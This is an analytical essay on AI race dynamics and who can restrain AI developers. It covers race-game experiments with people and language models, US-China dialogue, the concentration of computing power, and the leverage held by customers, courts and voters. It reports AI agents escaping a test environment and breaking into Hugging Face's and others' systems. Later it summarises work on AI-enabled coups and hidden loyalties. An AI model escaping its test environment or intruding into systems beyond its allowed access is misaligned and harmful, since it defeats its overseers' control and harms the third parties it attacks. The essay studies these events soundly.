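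Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less confident that governments are afraid. They expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains theoretical. That makes a pre-emptive attack on a rival's AI programme less likely, but it also weakens the fear that would lead a government to slow its own. President Trump has declared that whoever wins in AI "wins", while the three researchers think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American race might provoke China to race too.

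Rendall and colleagues also point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that its capabilities are hard to measure precisely. Russia and the United States could count each other's silos from space even after inspections stopped. Two governments that had promised to pace AI would have less evidence of what the other was doing, so each could miss real cheating or suspect cheating that had not happened.

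### How people behave in a simplified AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people respond to a rival. They paired participants recruited online, and each person played a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps. The table shows what a player earned in each round.

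| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| You choose Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| You choose Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and nobody knew which would be the last. The company that was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, or half of it in a tie. Only a winner could suffer a setback, and it would then lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe.

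In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect 61 each if the maximum risk is 10 per cent, but only 27 at 60 per cent and 7 at 90 per cent. Mutual safety is therefore far better at the higher risks, but either player can gain by breaking it. Even at 90 per cent, a player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival that always chooses Safe wins the whole prize and can expect 99, while the rival gets less than 9.

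Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was higher, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. Participants behaved much the same at 60 and 90 per cent. (The researchers added the 10 per cent group later.)

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 people. The clearest was that people tended to copy their rival's last move. For a player who was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe. Players who were ahead also seemed to take fewer risks, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The evidence that people respond to a rival's conduct is stronger than the evidence for the effect in the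 paper's title. Both findings came from analyses the researchers had not planned, so they need a fresh test.

Copying a rival can support restraint or destroy it. In the researchers' simulation of a population whose members imitate successful strategies, the best strategy is to begin with Safe and then copy the rival when the maximum risk is 90 per cent, but to begin with Unsafe and then copy when it is 60 per cent. Real participants' behaviour changed less sharply with the risk, and their first choices helped to predict their later ones.

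In the experiment, a setback hurts only the winner, so the results show how people reciprocate when their risks endanger only themselves. If a rival's Unsafe choice could also ruin them, people might hold back more, or they might decide that their own caution was pointless.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play this game against copies of themselves and compared them with the human participants. The table shows how often each chose Unsafe in the first five rounds, and how much a statistical model relied on the opponent's last move, one of its five inputs, to predict the next choice.

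| Player | Unsafe choices | Weight of the opponent's last move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| People | 56% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did but hardly reacted to its opponent, so retaliating against it would probably have had little effect. The figure for Claude Opus 5 is misleading because the model chose Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Its opponent's last move merely indicated the risk level.

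Instructions mattered more than any of this. Changing the description of the company's executive from the most cautious to the most willing to take risks raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. As with the pricing agents, the restraint of such systems depends heavily on what their owners tell them. It is unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate check, a small older model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37 per cent of the time.

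Adding players should make restraint harder in this game. A player who pulls ahead from a tie no longer has to share the prize, so it gains 50 in a two-player race and 80 in a five-player race. Pham and colleagues ran races with three, four and five players using only the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16, 27 and 22 per cent of its decisions, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily as the number of players increased.

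GPT-5.4-nano seems to have taken far more risks with three or more players than with two. But the researchers did not run a matching two-player version, the payoffs and instructions also changed with the number of players, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size. The researchers therefore do not claim that the number of players had an effect. The best evidence on that question still comes from oligopoly experiments, where restraint mostly disappeared when a third firm was added.

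### What developers and governments have done

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Such a condition makes a firm's restraint depend on its rivals' progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that is level with a racing rival gains no safety by slowing down alone, however great the danger, so the change doesn't prove that Anthropic had become less worried.

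Amodei's call for pacing in September relied more on joint action. According to the news agency ANI, he committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators whatever others did, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Direct reciprocity can begin this way, with a main rival matching an unconditional move. But these commitments covered only inspection, and neither firm promised to slow down by making them. Because of what happened in February, rivals have reason to doubt any promise by Anthropic to hold back alone. They would rely less on its word if evaluators could report what it was building.

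In late September, the United States and China also agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to both governments' accounts quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House expected a meeting by November.

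That month the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the dialogue had begun. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and to warn each other promptly about serious incidents. UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*, citing The Hindu, adds that he wanted to cooperate on shared risks while staying realistic about the rivalry. He hoped to advance the dialogue at the Shenzhen summit on 18 and 19 November.

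The summit, held days after Washington's new chip rule, brought no agreement on technology. Each government was trying to keep the other from getting what it needed, and neither was offering to slow its own development in return for the other's restraint.

The incident channel resembles the missile-launch warnings that continued after New START ended. A government whose AI system escaped control or attacked foreign computers would want its rival to know it was an accident, so it would have reason to use the channel even if it had little trust in the other side. Comparing safety tests could also help both governments, unless the details revealed how capable a new model was. Both governments could keep these promises and still develop AI as fast as they can.

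## If a few hold advanced AI, who could still punish them?

Rival governments and developers have so far promised each other little restraint. Stronger restraint would have to come from outsiders such as customers, lenders, courts and voters. How much they can do depends partly on how few companies and countries hold the technology.

### How concentrated is advanced AI?

Several companies make models of similar ability. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index of language model ability. The table lists a strong model from each of nine developers, as of June 2026.

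| Developer | Country | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark | 154.6 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 |
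| xAI | United States | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 |

The top two scores are too close to separate. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points in early 2026, or about four months of progress. In cyber skills the gap was six to seven months. Epoch AI also found that every leading model since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months and never by less than four.

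AI models don't hold the lead for long. GPT-4 stayed on top for about a year after March 2023, but since February 2024 the lead has changed 17 times, and a typical model has kept it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Those changes are between models, so the new leader doesn't always come from a different company. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, seems to have overtaken the company's own GPT-5.4 Pro. Systems used only internally don't have published scores, so the real gaps may be wider.

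Computing power is far more concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of it has ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned over 70 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, while all Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs, mostly from cloud companies on that list.

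### What an audience needs

An audience can restrain a power only if it sees what the power does, holds something the power needs, and is willing to withhold it. Weakness in one condition compounds weakness in the others, so moderate weakness in all three can leave almost no restraint.

With the first section's numbers, a developer gains 50 at once from a reckless act and loses 9 for each counterpart that withdraws. A developer with 100 customers would lose 900 if they all left. But if only half of them hear of the act, a quarter of those could manage with another supplier, and a quarter of those care enough to leave, then about three customers leave. The developer loses about 28, which is less than it gained. If twice as many could manage with another supplier, about six would leave, and the developer would lose about 56 and do better to be careful.

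### Who found out about the intrusions of 2026?

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models got out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit, notes OpenAI's claim that it learned of the breach only days later, when Hugging Face told it. *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), a Reuters report in Insurance Journal, adds that by then Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew about it.

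Other AI companies have had incidents like OpenAI's. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests dating back to April, according to the news agency Anadolu. Meta has also reported intrusions by its AI systems, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

The public knows about only some of these events. California says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had made only 27 of those cases public, according to an NBC News report cited in *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP. The state also accuses the company of answering its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified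 the organisations affected. No court has yet tested either account.

Nobody at OpenAI chose to attack Hugging Face, so fear of a bad reputation could not have stopped the agents directly. But that fear could have influenced earlier decisions, such as how closely to monitor the tests. A developer has less reason to pay for close monitoring if it expects nobody to find out about lapses.

Officials reacted within weeks. In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*), and Alabama issued a subpoena on 24 August. In September, the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, first reported in *Scoop* (Solender and Curi, 2026), and senators from both parties sent questions. California opened an inquiry that month and sued OpenAI on 16 November. A few days earlier,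 the campaign group Public Citizen and other non-profits had asked a court to halt development at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, according to *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, published by the Russian trade site Sostav.

In August, OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. On the day California sued, OpenAI announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its pre-release testing (Mills, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*). The timing suggests that outside pressure helped bring about these concessions, although OpenAI also had its own reasons to fear agents it could not contain.

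### Customers, investors and lenders

Customers mostly met the first condition, because the Hugging Face attack was in the news for months. OpenAI also needs their business, but few had a strong reason to withdraw it, because the victims were other organisations. OpenAI said the incident had not affected its customers' data or its commercial services.

Switching also punishes a supplier only if a better-behaved one is available. OpenAI's spokesman told NPR that the lawsuit singled out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had found. That describes the customer's position well, though it may be a weak legal defence. A customer who left OpenAI over the intrusions would have found that Anthropic had disclosed intrusions of its own.

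OpenAI's revenue seems to have kept growing. In mid-August The Business Times put its annual rate at over $40 billion, and on 29 September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion. If both figures are right, new sales outweighed any loss of customers, but outsiders can't tell from them how much business OpenAI lost. If a tenth of its revenue had gone elsewhere, for example, the rate would have been about $78 billion without those losses. OpenAI began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, between the two reports, which could explain much of the growth. Large customers may also be bound by contracts for a year or more, and the two reports may have counted revenue differently.

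Investors and lenders can do more damage than customers, because developers spend heavily long before they are paid back. Epoch AI notes that spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year. Investors don't appear to have used this power in 2026. Bloomberg reported in late September that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. The deal was not complete, but a company that expected its investors to punish it would hardly have aimed so high.

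Investors respond to effects on their own returns. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November during a scandal that raised questions about chip sales to China, the company lost roughly $1 trillion in market value within days, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). President Trump lobbied the board, which reinstated Huang 11 days after he left. Shareholders can react fast, but here they were reacting to the loss of a leader. If regulators or courts made intrusions expensive, investors would have a reason to care about those too.

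Of those who could punish an AI developer, its cloud providers have the most to withhold. OpenAI runs mainly on computers owned by Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic on those of Google and Amazon. A provider that cut off either developer could do it more harm in a day than thousands of customers could in a year. But the providers earn a lot of money from these developers, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon also own stakes in the ones they supply, so a cutoff would hurt the providers too.

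### Employees and outside evaluators

Employees often know of dangerous conduct before anyone else, and for now AI developers can't work without them. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back as chief executive within five days. A mass threat over safety would be harder to organise, because many employees own shares in the company, and those who doubt that rivals would slow down too may see little point in resigning.

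Employees can also inform people who hold other kinds of power, as the signatories of the "Pacing the Frontier" letter tried to do. Signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a job, so it is weaker evidence that someone would withhold their labour, but outsiders can use what employees say. California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI staff who warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. If that is true, the company was weakening the audience best able to observe its conduct.

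Outside evaluators, such as the four that OpenAI named, can tell others what they find, but they have little to withhold from a developer as punishment, so their reports matter only if someone else acts on them. They may also hesitate to report bad news, because the developer can choose someone else next time. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft law that partly addresses this. Developers could pay their evaluators only if the payment didn't depend on the results, and an evaluator that found an imminent danger would have to tell the US Commerce Department within 72 hours. These rules would not stop a developer from hiring a more lenient evaluator the following year.

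Evaluation may also be getting harder. Nat Purser, whose institute campaigns for compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that it is increasingly difficult to understand why AI models do what they do (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

### What courts and regulators can withhold

Courts and regulators can demand documents, impose penalties and forbid conduct, but their penalties are sometimes too small to matter. California's frontier AI law (SB 53) allows a fine of at most $1 million per violation, which OpenAI, with revenue of $40 billion a year, takes in about every 13 minutes. California is also seeking a court order to stop unsafe testing. The order would cost the company far more than a fine, but it could take years to win because the state is relying on general public nuisance and unfair competition laws that were not written for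 AI agents.

The federal government has preferred promises from developers, and Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. In September, Altman, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House accord with Trump, which provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety. The accord may let more people see what developers do, but it gives no one a benefit to withhold from a developer that breaks it.

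The draft law described by Bot Mutiny came from Anthropic. It would let the government block a model only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The Hugging Face attack fits two of those categories, but its known harm, access to five sets of customer data, was far below the threshold, so the government would have had to show that much worse harm was imminent. The draft would also override some state laws, although states have so far been the quickest to act against OpenAI. It drew a backlash that put Anthropic on the defensive, according to *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026).

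Anthropic and OpenAI still say they want stricter rules. Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, reports that their leaders repeated the call on 30 November and pointed to their own decisions to pause models that fell short of their standards. A developer that would slow down if its rivals did has an honest reason to want stricter rules, since a law would bind its rivals too. But a developer can also gain by shaping the law that will restrain it.

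### Smaller states

A few smaller countries have companies whose products neither superpower can replace quickly. One Taiwanese company makes most of the chips in American data centres, according to Stanford HAI (2026), and a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The European Union controls access to a large market. Its AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for providers of general-purpose models, or up to $1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of $40 billion.

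These countries have often used their leverage on behalf of one power against the other. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019. Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence and could hardly stop chip shipments to punish an American developer. Most states have neither chips nor a large market. California alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. A small country attacked this way could do little more than complain or stop using the company's products.

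Fear of further demands may make some small states more willing to resist, as it did in Sechser's account of Finland. They would do better to use their leverage together, since a power can usually replace a single supplier or customer that refuses.

### Voters

Voters can remove a leader, and James Fearon's 1994 article *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* explains how this power affects disputes with rival states. He used the term "audience cost" for the damage a leader suffers at home after making a public threat and then retreating. Suppose a government would lose 2 by giving way in a dispute and 5 by fighting, so it gives way. If it has made a public threat and voters would punish a retreat with a further loss of 4, it would lose 6 by giving way, so it fights. Its rival can foresee this and may back down first. Fearon concluded that democracies can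 make more believable threats because their leaders answer to more people.

Later evidence is mixed. In a 2007 survey experiment, Michael Tomz found that disapproval of an American president was about 16 percentage points higher if he threatened to use force and then backed down than if he had stayed out. In 2011, Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard examined real crises and found that leaders seldom make threats clear enough to commit them to acting, and that the public cares more about the policy than about whether leaders are consistent. The historian Marc Trachtenberg studied about a dozen crises between great powers and found little sign that audience costs had decided any of them. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger argued in 2016 that part of the disapproval in experiments like Tomz's is a reaction to the president making a threat at all.

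The audiences Fearon describes punish leaders for retreating, so they don't necessarily make a power gentler. A president who has promised to win the AI race could lose support at home for agreeing to slow down. Kertzer and Brutger found voters who dislike belligerence itself. Such voters would be more useful to a foreign country facing ruthless demands.

American voters seem willing to punish someone over AI. In a September poll reported by the Associated Press, 64 per cent thought it was developing too fast. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll from November's congressional elections in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The question combined the two, so some of those voters may have been thinking of data centres' effect on their electricity bills.

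The elections gave Democrats at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. These majorities can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, which would help others see what developers do. Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of the votes in each chamber, so if every member voted, Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The Associated Press reports that Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. Voters in other countries have no say in American elections, and China's government doesn't face competitive elections.

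### Could AI make audiences unnecessary?

These audiences matter only as long as powers need them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that governments and economies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, consumers and soldiers. If AI systems fill those roles more cheaply, this dependence shrinks. Nobody has to plan it, because any company or state that keeps relying on people may fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues also expect the losses to reinforce one another, because people with less economic weight have less political influence to protect their economic position.

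In the first section's example, six counterparts were enough to deter a ruthless demand. If machines could replace four fifths of what each counterpart withholds, deterring the demand would take 28.

Oil-rich states offer a rough comparison, since a government funded by oil needs less from its citizens. In 2001 Michael Ross found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that growing reliance on oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Political scientists still disagree about the effect of oil on democracy. Even an oil state needs soldiers, but advanced AI might remove that need too.

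*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, focuses on soldiers and officials. Anyone seizing power has always needed many of them to cooperate, and they can refuse, as some Soviet units did during the failed coup of August 1991. AI systems that obey one leader could do their work instead. Someone could also build a hidden loyalty into systems that appear to serve the state, or a small group could keep the strongest models for itself. A coup could happen much faster than gradual disempowerment and might need only a few people in the right positions.

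Both papers describe possible futures. In late 2026, developers still need human engineers, paying customers and permission to build, and no government has machines that could replace its army. Critics of both arguments have three main reasons to think that powers will keep needing others.

### Chips, close followers and law

Advanced AI depends on a long supply chain. Nvidia provides over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Stanford HAI, and has most of its chips made in Taiwan. Suppliers can't easily stop a developer from using chips it already has, but they can keep it from keeping up by refusing to sell it more. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. A developer that got no new chips for a year, while everyone else kept growing at that rate, would end the year with less than a third of its former share of that capacity.

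This leverage restrains some powers much more than others. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States, and that Huawei, China's leading chip maker, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Washington can therefore restrict the supply of chips to China and to American developers, while only a few allies that depend on Washington could restrict America's supply.

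When developers are closely matched, customers and governments can switch from one to another. If the best open-weight models stay only a few months behind, a country that loses access to an American model can run a slightly older one on its own computers, provided it has enough of them. But small gaps also give each developer a reason to hurry, which makes it harder to pace AI development. The gaps may also grow. Epoch AI expects that the top laboratories could take a much larger share of the world's computing power within a few years. If AI also speeds up AI research, a company that is four months ahead may be able to turn that into a much longer lead.

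Law can make a power answer to people it no longer needs, as long as someone enforces it. Davidson and his co-authors propose that developers make AI systems refuse to help with a coup and let outsiders check them for hidden loyalties. The systems would then refuse to take part, as reluctant soldiers do now. But in the AI race game, how cautiously language models acted depended heavily on their instructions, so such a rule is only as reliable as the people who control those instructions.

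People can also get laws passed more easily while powers still need something from them. American voters have approved over 40 local measures restricting data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. Developers can't yet get the land, electricity and permits they need without the consent of people who live nearby.
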